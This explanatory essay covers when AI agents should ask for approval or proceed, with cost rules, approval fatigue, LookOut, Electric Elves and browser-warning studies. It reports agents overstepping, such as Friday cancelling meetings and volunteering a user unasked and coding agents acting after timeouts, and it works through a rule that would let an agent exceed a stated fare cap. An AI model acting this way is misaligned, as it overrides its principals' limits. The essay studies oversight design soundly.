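# When an AI agent should ask and when it should proceed

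## What an agent weighs when it asks or proceeds

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps by using tools to run commands, fill in web forms, send messages or move files. Unlike a chatbot, which returns text and leaves a person to decide what to do with it, an agent acts on its own output, looks at the result and picks the next step. It therefore runs into situations that nobody foresaw when they gave it the task. Each time, it can stop and ask a person, or it can carry on.

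Suppose a traveller asks an agent to book the 9:10 flight to Chicago on Tuesday for a work trip, but the flight has sold out. The same airline has seats at 6:30, and a competitor leaves at 13:00. The agent could ask what to do, or buy the 6:30 ticket on the guess that the traveller still wants a morning flight. It could also check the traveller's calendar, find a meeting at noon and rule out the 13:00 flight without asking. If the agent asks about every seat and baggage option, the traveller might as well book the trip alone. But buying a nonrefundable 6:30 ticket without asking is risky, because the traveller may have preferred to fly the night before or move the meeting.

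### Permission and information

An agent's principals are the people or organisations it works for and whose wishes it should follow, here the traveller and the employer who pays. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models distinguishes principals from third parties, whose interests the model should consider but whose instructions it need not follow. The agent should therefore treat a banner promoting an upgrade on the airline's website as information, not as an instruction it has to follow.

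The harness is the software around the model that gives it tools, manages the information available to it and can hold an action back until someone approves it. Liu (2026), in *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness*, describes it as the layer that mediates between a model's output and external action. In an example from Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice*, an agent files expense receipts, and its harness might include an instruction to flag anything over a hundred dollars. An agent can pause because the model chooses to ask or because the harness stops it regardless of the model's choice. A trigger is a condition that makes the agent stop, such as an expense over a hundred dollars.

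An agent usually asks its principal through an approval prompt or a clarifying question. An approval prompt requests a yes or no to one specific action ("Buy this ticket for $500?"). A clarifying question requests information the agent lacks about what the principal wants ("Would you rather fly on Monday night?"). The two are easy to confuse because both interrupt the same person in the same window, but an answer to one does not settle the other. *Authorization Closure Graph* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) describes a traveller who has authorised fares up to $100 when the current quote is $120. The agent has all the facts but lacks permission to buy the ticket. In the opposite case, a customer who explains why they want to cancel a reservation has supplied a detail the form requires but has not yet approved the cancellation.

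*Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) sorts an agent's reasons for pausing by what is missing. If a manager writes "give Sarah a bonus" without saying which Sarah or how much, the agent has a specification gap and should ask for exactly those details. If the next step would commit the principal to something they have not clearly approved, the agent has an authority gap and should request approval, naming the action and its consequences. If the agent cannot confirm a fact it is relying on, such as whether a payment went through, it has a verification gap. It should then run one limited check itself and hand over to a person only if the check fails. Many apparent questions are of this last kind, or can be answered from a calendar or an old email, and don't need anyone's attention.

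### Two errors and who pays for them

An agent over-asks when it interrupts for an answer it didn't need, and under-asks when it proceeds without one it did need. Over-asking immediately takes a little of the principal's time, since they have to read the question, answer it and wait. Under-asking usually does no harm, because most guesses turn out fine, but occasionally it does a great deal. That harm may also fall on someone who never dealt with the agent, such as a colleague whose files it deleted or the recipient of an email that nobody meant to send. Anthropic's constitution counts both as failures, objecting to needless check-ins on simple tasks and to actions that could cause severe or irreversible harm.

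Developers have their own reasons to favour agents that proceed. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian argue that agents are penalised for pausing under the usual performance measures, such as the share of tasks completed and the number of turns taken. A test that checks only the final state of a database gives a lucky guess the same credit as a verified answer. They call the resulting pressure to proceed "compliance bias".

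### When asking pays

Four quantities are enough for a basic rule. Let p be the chance that the principal does not want the action, and L the loss if it goes ahead anyway. Let r be the chance that the person, once asked, notices the problem and stops it, and c the cost of the interruption. An agent that proceeds without asking has an expected loss of p × L. An agent that asks incurs c for certain, and an unwanted action still slips past the person with probability 1 − r, which makes the expected cost c + p × (1 − r) × L. Asking is the cheaper course when

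p × r × L > c

Suppose an agent has found a $500 nonrefundable replacement flight that meets all the traveller's requirements. There is a 2% chance that the traveller doesn't want it, which would waste the full $500, and reading the approval prompt takes $1 worth of time. A reviewer who catches 90% of unwanted purchases saves an average of 0.02 × 0.9 × $500 = $9 per prompt. One who catches 10% saves only $1, so the prompt breaks even. Below that rate, the prompt loses money but still leaves a record that a person approved the purchase.

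*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses a more general form of the rule that suits clarifying questions. The agent compares the expected result of its best action now with the expected result of its best action after hearing the answer, averaged over the possible answers. The difference is the value of the question, and the agent asks only if that value exceeds the cost of asking. Suppose the agent is 70% sure that the traveller prefers the 6:30 flight to the 13:00, and the wrong choice would do $100 worth of harm. Acting now carries an expected loss of $30, so a reliable answer is worth $30. If the calendar shows a noon meeting and the agent's confidence rises to 99%, the answer is worth $1 and the question is hardly worth asking. If the agent would book the same flight whatever the reply, the question is worth nothing, however unsure the agent is about the traveller's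 tastes.

This is why a fixed confidence threshold is a poor rule on its own. An agent that is 60% sure about a seat preference can go ahead, but one that is 98% sure about a $500 purchase should probably ask.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) considers long tasks, where the expected harm of an unreviewed action grows with the share of actions that go unreviewed, because later steps build on earlier mistakes. Without that growth, the best policy is to review every action if the expected harm of an action exceeds the cost of reviewing it, and otherwise to review none. When harm does grow this way, reviewing only some actions can be best, even for a low-stakes agent. In the book's example, the expected harm is a third of the review cost, and the best policy is to review about a fifth of the actions. The calculation counts only the harm from unreviewed actions, which amounts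 to setting r at 1.

A harder objection is that the rule makes permission depend on probability. Suppose the agent in the example of the $120 fare and the $100 cap estimates that 95% of travellers would accept the extra $20. Then p × r × L is 0.05 × 0.9 × $20, or 90 cents, which is less than the $1 interruption. Under the rule, the agent should buy the ticket even though the traveller set a limit. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) avoids this by having the agent check its authorisation before it weighs costs. An agent that does not know whether it has authority may not act, but it may ask for it. One could instead assign a dollar value to the broken promise and add it to L, though it is hard to see where the figure would come from. Checking authorisation first looks like the better design for limits that a principal has stated, and the rule can govern other cases.

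### Triggers as stand-ins for p and L

An agent has to estimate p and L, and its estimates are least reliable when they matter most, because an agent that has misread an instruction will also underestimate the chance that it has. Designers therefore rely on triggers that are easier to observe. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists reversibility, scope, confidence, cost and novelty, and much of the writing on agents includes similar lists.

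- Cost tracks L. The more an action spends, the more the principal loses if it was unwanted.
- Irreversibility also tracks L. If someone can undo an action, the loss is at most the trouble of undoing it plus whatever happened in between; if nobody can, the loss stands, and it may also close off later corrections.
- Novelty tracks p. If the agent has never taken this kind of action for this principal, it has no history of acceptance to go on.
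- Uncertainty about the instruction tracks p as well, and it usually calls for a clarifying question, since a yes to one proposed action may leave the instruction as vague as before.
- Going beyond the task's scope tracks p, because an action the task did not call for is more likely to be unwelcome. As *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) points out, an agent can stay inside its technical permissions and still exceed the task. (*The Hitchhiker's Guide* uses "scope" for something else, the reach of an action into external systems or other people's affairs, and that bears on L.)

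The conditions for asking need concrete wording before software can apply them. The system in *Magentic-UI* (2025) has a language model judge whether a proposed action is irreversible, harmful or otherwise consequential. The model's instructions list submitting a form, sending an email and making a purchase as examples of actions that need approval, and typing an ordinary search query as one that does not. When in doubt, the model must require approval.

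That last instruction is prudent only if an extra prompt adds almost no burden. None of the five triggers measures c or r. A list of triggers can identify risky actions, but it can't show how many prompts a person can usefully read.

### Why r is not fixed

The worked example held the catch rate constant, but in practice it can fall as the number of prompts grows. Three terms describe how. Habituation is a weaker response to a stimulus after repeated exposure, and it can happen even when a person isn't tired. Approval fatigue is the decline in people's scrutiny when they face many approval prompts. Rubber-stamping, which can follow, is approving a request without judging it.

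People rubber-stamp for other reasons too. *Let the Agent Do It?* mentions delivery pressure and the wish to keep moving, and warns against reading a run of approvals as growing trust. The prompt itself can also be a cause. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) observes that coding agents often display a command without its effects, so approving a routine-looking request to run a setup script authorises whatever code the script contains. In that case r would be low even for a fresh, careful reader, and fewer prompts would not help.

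Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models the decline with a formula in which the reviewer is fully reliable up to some number of requests, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further one, down to a floor of 20%. For the $500 ticket, with capacity set at 25 requests, a prompt within capacity saves $10 and the 65th saves $2. Each needless prompt also takes 20 cents off the value of every later prompt on the declining part of the curve. If there are thirty of those, a needless prompt that seemed to cost $1 really costs $7. Turan assumed this curve and did not fit it to people, so the dollar figures only illustrate the mechanism. But with any falling curve, an agent that asks five hundred times a day may be less safe than one that asks five times, because the dangerous request arrives when nobody is reading closely any more.

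### Between asking and proceeding

An agent usually has options between asking first and proceeding silently. It can proceed and report, for instance by booking a refundable fare and telling the traveller how to cancel it. The traveller reads the message at a convenient moment, which lowers c, and the loss from a wrong booking shrinks to the cost of undoing it. This fails if the ticket is nonrefundable or if the traveller ignores reports as readily as prompts.

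The agent can also do the reversible part first. It compares fares, enters the passenger's details and stops at the payment page. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian recommend preparing in this way before any request for approval, since the person then authorises a specific purchase at a specific price. Preparing first may also raise r, because a concrete request is easier to judge than a vague one.

The agent can also ask and keep working on something else. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, divide the burden of a question into the interruption when it arrives, the time the person spends answering, and the delay to the task. The agent can fill the delay with work that does not depend on the answer, and they show that an agent with more of this work can do better by asking sooner. While it waits, it can also keep searching the calendar and old emails. If it finds the answer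 there, it can withdraw the question, so the traveller is interrupted but does not have to answer. They assume every human answer is correct, so their model accounts for the person's time but not for the person's mistakes.

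## Two early assistants that calculated when to ask

Long before language models could run commands, researchers were weighing the drawbacks of asking a question against those of guessing wrong. In the late 1990s, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research built this comparison into LookOut, an assistant that worked with the Outlook email program to help people schedule meetings. In 2000, a group at the University of Southern California began using a related method daily in Electric Elves, a team of software office assistants, after running into problems when people didn't answer an assistant's questions.

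### LookOut

Horvitz (1999), in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, describes LookOut, a program that analyses each email as its user opens it. If a colleague proposes meeting "tomorrow afternoon", LookOut works out the day from the email's date, opens the calendar and drafts an appointment for the user to correct or save. If it can't work out the day, it shows the most likely week and leaves the rest to the user. Horvitz reasoned that a smaller service done correctly is better than a precise guess that someone has to undo. *Proactive Service Agents* now treats such drafts and suggestions as a separate option from staying silent, asking and acting.

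LookOut first estimates how likely the user is to want an appointment. It uses a text classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples to sort messages into categories. Horvitz trained it on about 1,000 emails, half of them relevant to the calendar and half not, and it outputs a probability for each new one. The classifier continues to learn during use. When someone opens the calendar soon after reading an email, LookOut stores that email as another relevant example without asking the user to label it.

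LookOut used the probability to decide whether to draft the appointment, do nothing, or ask. In one mode, an animated character asked aloud, and the user could say "sure" or "go away". A yes showed what the user wanted and gave LookOut permission to go ahead. That was enough because the user still reviewed the draft before saving it.

### Deriving the two thresholds

Let g be the probability that the user wants an appointment. Each option has one score if the user wants an appointment and another if they don't. Horvitz gives the algebra but no numbers, so the scores here are only illustrative.

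| Option | User wants it | User does not want it |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 1 | 0 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 1 |
| Ask | 0.8 | 0.7 |

Asking scores less than the right guess in either case, because the question takes the user's time. The expected score of each option is the average of its two scores, weighted by g:

- Acting: g × 1 + (1 − g) × 0 = g
- Doing nothing: g × 0 + (1 − g) × 1 = 1 − g
- Asking: g × 0.8 + (1 − g) × 0.7 = 0.7 + 0.1g

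If LookOut could not ask, it would act whenever g exceeded 0.5. If it can ask, asking is better than doing nothing once g exceeds 0.3 / 1.1, or about 0.27, the point where 0.7 + 0.1g = 1 − g. Acting is better than asking once g exceeds 0.7 / 0.9, or about 0.78, the point where g = 0.7 + 0.1g. LookOut should therefore ask when g is between 0.27 and 0.78.

Each threshold is the loss from the bolder option if the user doesn't want the appointment, divided by that loss plus the gain if they do. Asking instead of staying silent loses 0.3 or gains 0.8, and acting instead of asking loses 0.7 or gains 0.2.

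Now suppose an unwanted action scores −4 instead of 0, perhaps because LookOut would send the invitation instead of drafting it. Going from a question to action then risks losing 4.7 to gain the same 0.2, and the upper threshold rises to 4.7 / 4.9, or about 0.96. The lower threshold stays at 0.27, since neither silence nor a question produces an unwanted action. (Horvitz keeps scores between 0 and 1. Adding 4 to every score and dividing by 5 restores that scale and leaves both thresholds where they were.)

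As questions become more burdensome, the range in which LookOut should ask narrows from both ends. If each score for asking in the original example drops by 0.1, LookOut should ask only between about 0.36 and 0.67. If each drops by 0.25, the thresholds meet at 0.5 and asking is never the best choice.

The simpler rule that compares p × r × L with c corresponds to the upper threshold, where the alternative to asking is to go ahead. LookOut also needs the lower threshold because nobody has given it a task. Most emails require no help, and an assistant that asked about each of them would be a nuisance.

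Horvitz expected the scores to change with the situation. An unwanted calendar window is worse for someone deep in other work, so the threshold for acting should rise. The window is less of a bother on a large screen. Failing to help is worse when the user is in a hurry, so the threshold should fall. Horvitz also timed how long several people read an email before opening the calendar themselves, and found that the delay rose with the email's length along an S-shaped curve. LookOut used this finding to delay its offer until the user had probably finished reading.

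When a user ignored the question, the character waited, made an apologetic gesture and disappeared. It waited longer if the appointment seemed likely, or if it heard the user say "hmmm". The equations include none of this, and they give asking the same score however long the answer takes. This omission mattered little for LookOut, because a user who ignored the question ended up in the same position as they would have without LookOut, and no one else was waiting for the reply.

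### The question nobody answered

In *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2002) describe Electric Elves, a system that gave each member of their research group a software proxy called Friday. Friday tracked its user's location, rescheduled meetings, volunteered the user to give presentations and ordered lunch. It reached the user through a dialogue box on a workstation, a handheld computer or a mobile phone. Its most frequent and hardest decision was whether the user would get to a meeting on time. The user generally had better information than Friday, but other people were usually waiting, and a late answer kept them sitting in the room.

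The first version of Friday learned from examples when to ask. For each decision, it recorded a dozen facts about the situation, asked the user what to do, and asked whether it should make such decisions alone in future. From the answers it learned one set of rules for what to do and another for when to hand the decision over. Early tests went well. But once Friday had handed a decision over, it waited indefinitely for an answer. When users didn't see the question, their colleagues turned up to meetings without them.

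The group then added a time-out, so that Friday decided alone if the user didn't answer within five minutes. This helped, but when the assistants began to run around the clock, they had four failures that Scerri and colleagues call dramatic. One assistant cancelled a meeting with the division director because it had generalised too far from its examples. Another cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the time-out forced it to choose. A third delayed a meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time. The fourth volunteered Tambe for a presentation he did not want to give.

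Five minutes was a poor choice because users often took longer to reply. They took five minutes on average at a workstation, an hour on the handheld, and two days when the question was whether to present at a research meeting. If the chance of a reply is the same in every minute, as Scerri and colleagues assume in their calculations with these averages, a five-minute time-out expires unanswered 37% of the time at the workstation, 92% of the time on the handheld, and nearly always on the presentation question. As a result, Friday usually made decisions that it had referred to users because it was not competent to make them.

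### Planning for silence

Scerri and colleagues replaced the single handover with a "transfer-of-control strategy", a planned sequence of steps that continues until someone makes the decision. They write the old time-out rule as H(5)A, which means the human (H) has five minutes to decide before the agent (A) does. They added a step called D, which changes the deadline, usually by postponing the meeting. In the strategy HDHA, Friday asks, postpones the meeting by 15 minutes if it hears nothing, asks again, and decides alone only if it still gets no answer.

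To compare strategies, they use four quantities: how good each party's decision would be, how likely a reply is at each moment, how much the delay costs the people waiting, and what it costs to move the deadline. For "ask, then act", with decision quality that does not change over time, the expected value comes to

(chance of a reply in time × quality of the user's decision) + (chance of no reply × quality of Friday's decision) − expected cost of waiting

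For important meetings, Scerri and colleagues treat the user's decision as about ten times as good as Friday's. If the two decisions score 10 and 1, and we ignore any harm from waiting for now, asking the user and waiting five minutes for a reply has an expected score of about 6.7 when the user is at a workstation. On the handheld it is 1.7, hardly more than the 1 that Friday gets by deciding at once. Postponing the meeting by 15 minutes, which gives the user 20 minutes to reply, adds about 3.1 at the workstation and 1.8 on the handheld. It adds less than 0.1 for a user who typically answers within a minute, because the reply would almost certainly have come anyway. Scerri and colleagues find the same pattern in their fuller model, where moving the deadline helps most when a reply is neither nearly certain nor very unlikely.

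The fuller model adds a waiting cost that rises exponentially. These are some of the expected values it gives for a user who stays in one place:

| Meeting and user's location | Act alone | Ask and wait indefinitely | Ask, then act | Ask, postpone, then act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small meeting, active participant in the office | 14.8 | −277 | 41.9 | 42.05 |
| Small meeting, active participant away from the department | 14.8 | −60 million | 31.4 | 28.0 |
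| Large meeting, passive participant in the office | 14.6 | −7 trillion | 30.74 | 30.65 |
| Large meeting, passive participant away from the department | 14.6 | −200 quadrillion | 14.6 | 7.7 |

The huge losses, including the one of seven trillion, come from the exponential curve and are not realistic estimates of the harm a late arrival does to a research group. The order within each row is more informative. Waiting indefinitely is always worst. In the last row, asking first is no better than acting alone, because the user is unlikely to answer in time and would contribute little to the meeting anyway.

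Taking the decision back is not always right, though. If delay does little harm, or the harm builds at a steady rate and a reply stays equally likely from one minute to the next, waiting until the user replies can be the best choice under the model. Higher stakes don't always lead to more questions either. As Scerri and colleagues raised the penalty for keeping co-workers waiting, Friday at first asked in more situations, because its own mistakes became more harmful, and then in fewer, because waiting for an answer became too harmful.

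Friday chose among strategies during the day using a Markov decision process, a model that lists the possible situations, the actions available in each and the probabilities of what follows. A program can use it to find the action with the best expected total reward over all later steps. The model of a single meeting had 2,800 situations, mostly because it divided time finely. A wrong cancellation carried a large penalty, so Friday asked before cancelling. A fourth postponement carried an infinite penalty, which prevented another run of 50 postponements.

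Users could also set limits that applied regardless of the expected values. Some barred Friday from moving meetings into the lunch hour, and users could bar it from acting on its own in the last five minutes before a meeting.

Fixed time-outs have since returned in coding agents. In *Make Claude Code wait for your answer again* (2026), a programmer describes how Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asked them to choose between approaches, then picked one itself and carried on after 60 seconds while they were still thinking. In *Increase the timeout for Ask Questions*, a user of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, complains of getting up to ten questions at once and losing half-written answers when the time ran out. Both tools treated users who were still thinking as if they had left, a mistake that LookOut's crude "hmmm" detector was meant to prevent.

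Tsukuboshi reports in *I investigated the automatic continuation setting (askUserQuestionTimeout)* that Claude Code now never times out by default, and also describes the annoyance of coming back to a long task and finding it stopped at a question. Neither timing out nor waiting indefinitely suits everyone, because the right wait depends on where the person is and what the agent would do without them.

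### Seven months in one office

Ten people used Electric Elves heavily between June and December 2000. Their Friday agents monitored nearly 700 meetings, fewer than 20 for some users and more than 250 for others. For most users, about half the meetings were delayed or cancelled, and Friday usually made at least half of those delays on its own. The system also ran auctions to choose speakers for seven research presentations. It picked the speaker itself in five and left the other two to a person, one because of a first-time visitor.

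Scerri and colleagues report that none of the four dramatic failures recurred after the new method replaced the learned rules. The remaining mistakes were usually small, such as asking a few minutes earlier than necessary. Group members sent very few emails about delayed meetings and often used Friday to order lunch.

This is good evidence that the method could run in a real office for months, which very few systems of the time had shown, but weaker evidence that Friday asked at the right moments. The three researchers were among the users, had no comparison group, and do not report how many postponements the user would have rejected. They concede that subjective feedback makes it hard to say which decisions were optimal.

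The model also left out some drawbacks for users. A few users started arriving a minute or two early in case Friday decided they were late and moved the meeting. Others disliked having their location posted on a web page. In their retrospective *Electric Elves*, Tambe, Bowring and colleagues (2008) put privacy and social norms among the project's main lessons.

### Where the numbers come from

LookOut's probabilities have a fairly good source, since users keep supplying examples as they work. But the thresholds need accurate probabilities, not only a correct ranking of emails. About 80% of the emails that the classifier scores at 0.8 should call for an appointment. If only 60% do, LookOut still acts, because 0.8 is above the upper threshold of 0.78, but the average value of acting is then 0.6, compared with 0.76 for asking. Horvitz does not report how accurate the probabilities were or whether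 the thresholds improved people's scheduling.

The utilities are harder to obtain. LookOut had default values, and users could enter their own or set the two thresholds directly. Setting a threshold is easier, but as Horvitz notes, it implicitly assumes a set of utilities. In Electric Elves, the designers chose the weights. When they varied three of them, Friday's behaviour barely changed near the values in use but shifted abruptly elsewhere. Rough guesses were good enough in that office, but a designer in another setting would have to repeat the check.

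Horvitz later measured the cost of interruptions. In *Learning and Reasoning about Interruption* (Horvitz and Apacible, 2003), people watched videos of themselves at work and marked when an interruption would have had a low, medium or high cost. They could also state how much they would pay to avoid an interruption at each level. Models then predicted the level from computer activity, calendars, cameras and microphones. For two people with five hours of recordings each, the models were right 73% and 64% of the time, compared with 53% and 37% for always guessing that person's most common level. When the researchers swapped the two people's models, accuracy fell to 32% and 28%, worse than the constant guess. A model trained on data from three people was right 55% and 66% of the time, but both test subjects were among the three, so the result is weak evidence of how well it would work for someone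 new.

Collecting data for a personal model takes up the attention that the model is supposed to save. In *BusyBody*, Horvitz, Koch and Apacible (2004) tested a program that interrupted people at intervals to ask whether they were busy. After several weeks, its predictions were right 70% to 87% of the time for four colleagues, who called the questions "somewhat annoying". If a question went unanswered while the person was typing or talking, the program recorded them as busy. One participant put the cost of an interruption at a dollar when busy and nothing when free. If there is a 30% chance that this person is busy, the expected cost of interrupting is 30 cents, which a program can compare with the value of an answer.

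A designer can get probabilities more easily by prompting a language model for them. Dong and colleagues tested their value-of-information rule on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping. It matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives, by up to 1.36 utility points when questions carried a high penalty.

*Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) tested an adapted version of Horvitz's calculation and got a less favourable result. The model listed up to five interpretations of what the user needed, gave each a probability, proposed up to four questions and predicted how the replies would change the probabilities. The agent asked the best question when it was expected to raise the probability of the leading interpretation by at least a set threshold. It interrupted about as often as an agent with a fixed budget of interruptions, but earned 4.5 points less reward. The test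 covered three GPT models and a single threshold, outside the rule's original setting. The adaptation also measured only how much the agent would learn and ignored how serious a mistake would be, which is central to Horvitz's calculation.

### One question at a time

Both early systems calculate the value of each question separately. Suppose twenty emails arrive in a morning and LookOut gives each a 0.3 chance of needing an appointment. With the original scores, asking is worth 0.73 and doing nothing 0.70, so LookOut asks about all twenty, and on average fourteen of the questions are about emails that don't need one. If the first ten questions annoy the user enough to lower the value of asking by 0.04, to 0.69, the other ten are no longer worth asking. LookOut could lower the value of asking when the user was concentrating on something else, but Horvitz's equations don't lower it to account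 for questions LookOut has already asked.

Neither system estimates the chance that the user answers carelessly. Scerri and colleagues assume that every reply is correct, for example that a user who asks for a 15-minute delay will arrive 15 minutes late. Horvitz's scores for asking could account for wrong answers, but he gives no way to estimate how common they are. Electric Elves models in detail whether the user will answer, but counts a yes given without thought as a success.

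Scerri and colleagues recognize part of the problem. They write that Friday plans for one decision in isolation, although a user who is handed many decisions at once is less likely to reply promptly to any of them. They left that for future work, and later models address it for several agents that share one person.

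## How people respond to repeated browser and phone warnings

Electric Elves treated every answer as if the user had thought it through. Whether designers can rely on that depends on how people respond after seeing dozens of similar requests, and much of the early evidence comes from web browsers and phones. Like an approval prompt, a browser's security warning interrupts people in the middle of a task and lets them turn back or continue. Researchers measure either the clickthrough rate, which is the share of warnings that people dismiss to continue, or adherence, which is the share they heed.

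Many security researchers assumed that people click through almost any warning. In a 2006 laboratory experiment, 15 of 22 participants quickly dismissed a warning without reading it, and only one could later describe it. In a later experiment, however, more than 40% of participants said the laboratory setting had influenced them to click through, because they felt safe there or wanted to finish the task. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) reviews both experiments and measures what people did on their own computers rather than in a laboratory.

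### Twenty-five million warnings

Akhawe and Felt counted responses to 25,405,944 warnings in Google Chrome and Mozilla Firefox, mostly in May and June 2013, using data from people who shared usage statistics with the browser makers. Two of the three types of warning, malware and phishing, appear when a site is on Google's list of sites that spread harmful software or trick visitors into giving up passwords. False alarms on that list are rare enough to ignore.

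Certificate warnings are much less reliable. A website proves its identity with a certificate, a digital document signed by a trusted authority. If the browser can't verify the certificate, someone on the network may be impersonating the site to read the visitor's data. But the site's owner may instead have let the certificate expire or set up the server badly, and the browser usually can't distinguish these mistakes from an attack.

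| Clickthrough rate | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware warning | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing warning | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Certificate warning | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Most people heeded five of the six warnings, all except Chrome's certificate warning. This is evidence against the idea that users ignore every warning.

A clickthrough rate includes sensible decisions as well as mistakes, though. One person clicks through because they haven't read the warning, and another because they know that their employer issued the certificate for its own internal site. Akhawe and Felt could not separate attacks from false alarms, so the catch rate (r in the earlier formula) can't be calculated from the 70.2% figure. If all the real attacks were among the 29.8% of warnings that people heeded, r would be 100%.

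There are signs that some users click through warnings without reading them, while others think first. Of the Chrome users who clicked through a certificate warning, 47% did so within 1.5 seconds, which is hardly enough time to read a paragraph. The same share of those who left had decided within 3.5 seconds. Users opened Chrome's longer explanation for only 1.6% of certificate warnings. But some Firefox users were evidently still thinking when they reached the last confirmation window. It had a ticked box that made the exception permanent, and users unticked it 21.3% of the times they saw it.

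### Why Chrome's certificate warning fared worse

Chrome users clicked through certificate warnings more often than Firefox users did. Doing so took one click in Chrome and three in Firefox, but Akhawe and Felt doubt that the extra clicks explain the difference. Chrome also had higher clickthrough rates for malware and phishing warnings, which took two clicks in Chrome and one in Firefox. About 85% of the people who reached the last confirmation window of Firefox's certificate warning went on to confirm.

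Part of the gap arises because the clickthrough rates exclude warnings that users could not bypass. Chrome did not let users bypass certificate warnings on a list of important sites that included Google, PayPal and Twitter. Warnings that could not be bypassed made up 20% of Chrome's certificate warnings and 1% of Firefox's. If Chrome users would have heeded all of them, their exclusion accounts for up to 15 of the 37 percentage points between the browsers.

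Another part of the difference in click-through rates comes from how the browsers handled repeat visits. By default, Firefox stored a user's exception for a site and stopped showing the warning, while Chrome showed it on every visit. Suppose someone leaves one site after a warning and visits another nine times despite its warning. In Firefox, that person sees two warnings and clicks through one, a rate of 50%. In Chrome, they see ten and click through nine, a rate of 90%, though they made the same decisions about the two sites. The eight extra warnings also give them practice in dismissing warnings, which Akhawe and Felt suspected made Chrome users pay less attention to later ones. They did not measure how often people returned to sites after clicking through a warning.

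The design of the warning mattered too. In *Experimenting At Scale With Google Chrome's SSL Warning*, Felt, Almuhimedi and colleagues showed some Chrome users a copy of Firefox's warning. (SSL is the older name for the encryption that certificates support.) Clickthrough fell from 67.9% to 56.1%. The copy lacked Firefox's final confirmation window, and after allowing for that, they estimated that design explained 12 to 20 percentage points of the gap between the two browsers. Adding pictures of a policeman, a criminal or a traffic light made little or no difference. Requiring a second click had almost no effect, since 98% of users who made the first click also made the second.

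Akhawe and Felt have some evidence about frequency as well. Chrome users saw three main kinds of certificate error:

| Error | Share of certificate warnings | Clickthrough rate | Time within which about half of clickthroughs happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issuer not trusted | 56.0% | 81.8% | 1.7 seconds |
| Name does not match | 25.0% | 62.8% | 2.2 seconds |
| Expired | 17.6% | 57.4% | 2.7 seconds |

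The more common the error, the more often and the faster people clicked through it. Fatigue would produce this pattern, but three data points can't establish it as the cause. Visitors' expectations could also explain the pattern. A site whose certificate comes from an untrusted issuer shows the same error on every visit, so regular visitors expect it, whereas an expired certificate causes an error on a site that used to work and may surprise them.

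### More adherence, little more understanding

Google then redesigned the warning. In *Improving SSL Warnings*, Felt, Ainslie and colleagues describe replacing a technical paragraph about certificates with a short statement that attackers might be trying to steal the user's information. They also made the button for leaving bright blue and hid the link for proceeding behind the word "Advanced". They call this "opinionated design" because the layout makes the recommended choice clear even to someone who doesn't read the text.

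In a controlled experiment with over 4,000 warnings per version, adherence was 30.9% for the old warning, 32.1% for the new text in the old layout, and 58.3% for the new text in the new layout, so nearly all of the gain came from the layout. When Google released the new design to everyone, adherence rose from 37% in the last month of the old version to 62%, and it was still 61% several months later. The rollout figures compare different periods, but each is based on more than 20 million warnings, and the controlled experiment also found a large increase.

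People understood the new warning only slightly better than the old one. Felt and colleagues asked people what might happen if they ignored the warning while checking email, and offered two answers: a hacker might read the email, or the computer might get malware. With the new text, 49.2% chose correctly, up from 37.7% with the old text but no better than chance. When asked what a hacker could see if they ignored the warning on a bank's site, 18% picked bank statements and 65% picked everything on the list, including documents on their own computer.

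The redesign got many more people to turn back, though it gave them little information about why they should. For certificate warnings this is probably a good trade, since people usually lose little by leaving a website. But Felt and colleagues also could not tell attacks from false alarms, so the new layout may have stopped harmless visits just as often as dangerous ones. In that case, it increased both the share of attacks stopped and the number of needless refusals.

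Most Chrome users saw at most one certificate warning a month, so there was also little habituation for the redesign to reduce.

### What repetition does to attention

Experiments that isolate the effect of repetition start from the well-known finding that nerve cells in the brain respond less to a picture a person has already seen, which is called repetition suppression. Neuroscientists disagree about whether this happens because the cells are briefly fatigued or because the brain responds less to whatever it expects to see, and there is some evidence for each explanation.

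In *Repetition of Computer Security Warnings Results in Differential Repetition Suppression Effects* (2020), Kirwan, Bjornn and colleagues scanned the brains of 22 people who looked at 20 security warnings and 20 screenshots of ordinary programs, six times each. They mixed in 20 screenshots that appeared only once, to check that any decline wasn't due to general tiredness. Responses in visual areas kept falling through all six showings. Some other regions responded more strongly to warnings than to ordinary screenshots, but the response to warnings there faded about as fast. Activity rose in two areas of a network associated with mind-wandering. Participants only had to press a key to show whether an image was common in their experience, so the study is about attention rather than decisions.

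Habituation also wears off, at least partly, after a rest without the stimulus, but a single laboratory session can't show whether a night's sleep is enough to undo the effect of a day of warnings. For *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), Vance, Jenkins and colleagues therefore scanned 15 people on five consecutive days while tracking their gaze. Each day's session had 260 images, including 40 warnings that appeared four times each. Half the warnings always looked the same, while the other half were "polymorphic", changing between showings with an added symbol, a red background, a jiggle or a zoom.

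The eye tracker counted fixations, the moments when a person's gaze rests on one spot. The average fell from 9.1 per viewing on the first day to 7.35 on the fifth. People regained about 0.37 of a fixation overnight, not enough to make up for the loss. The decline was slower for polymorphic warnings, which changed in appearance. Across the week, each further viewing reduced fixations by about 0.091 for these warnings and 0.115 for the fixed ones.

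### Three weeks of app permissions

People see far fewer than 160 security warnings in half an hour at home. They may also look at a warning less but still respond correctly, because they recognise it at a glance. Vance and colleagues addressed both problems with a field experiment on people's own Android phones.

The researchers built an app store, told students it had nothing to do with the research team, and asked them to install and rank three apps from it every weekday for three weeks. Before each installation, the store listed the permissions the app requested. Some were harmless, such as setting an alarm. Four were risky: charging purchases to the user's credit card, deleting photos, recording audio at any time, and selling browsing data. The researchers told the students never to install an app with a risky permission, made them pass a quiz on the four, and warned that they could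 lose course credit if they broke the rule too often.

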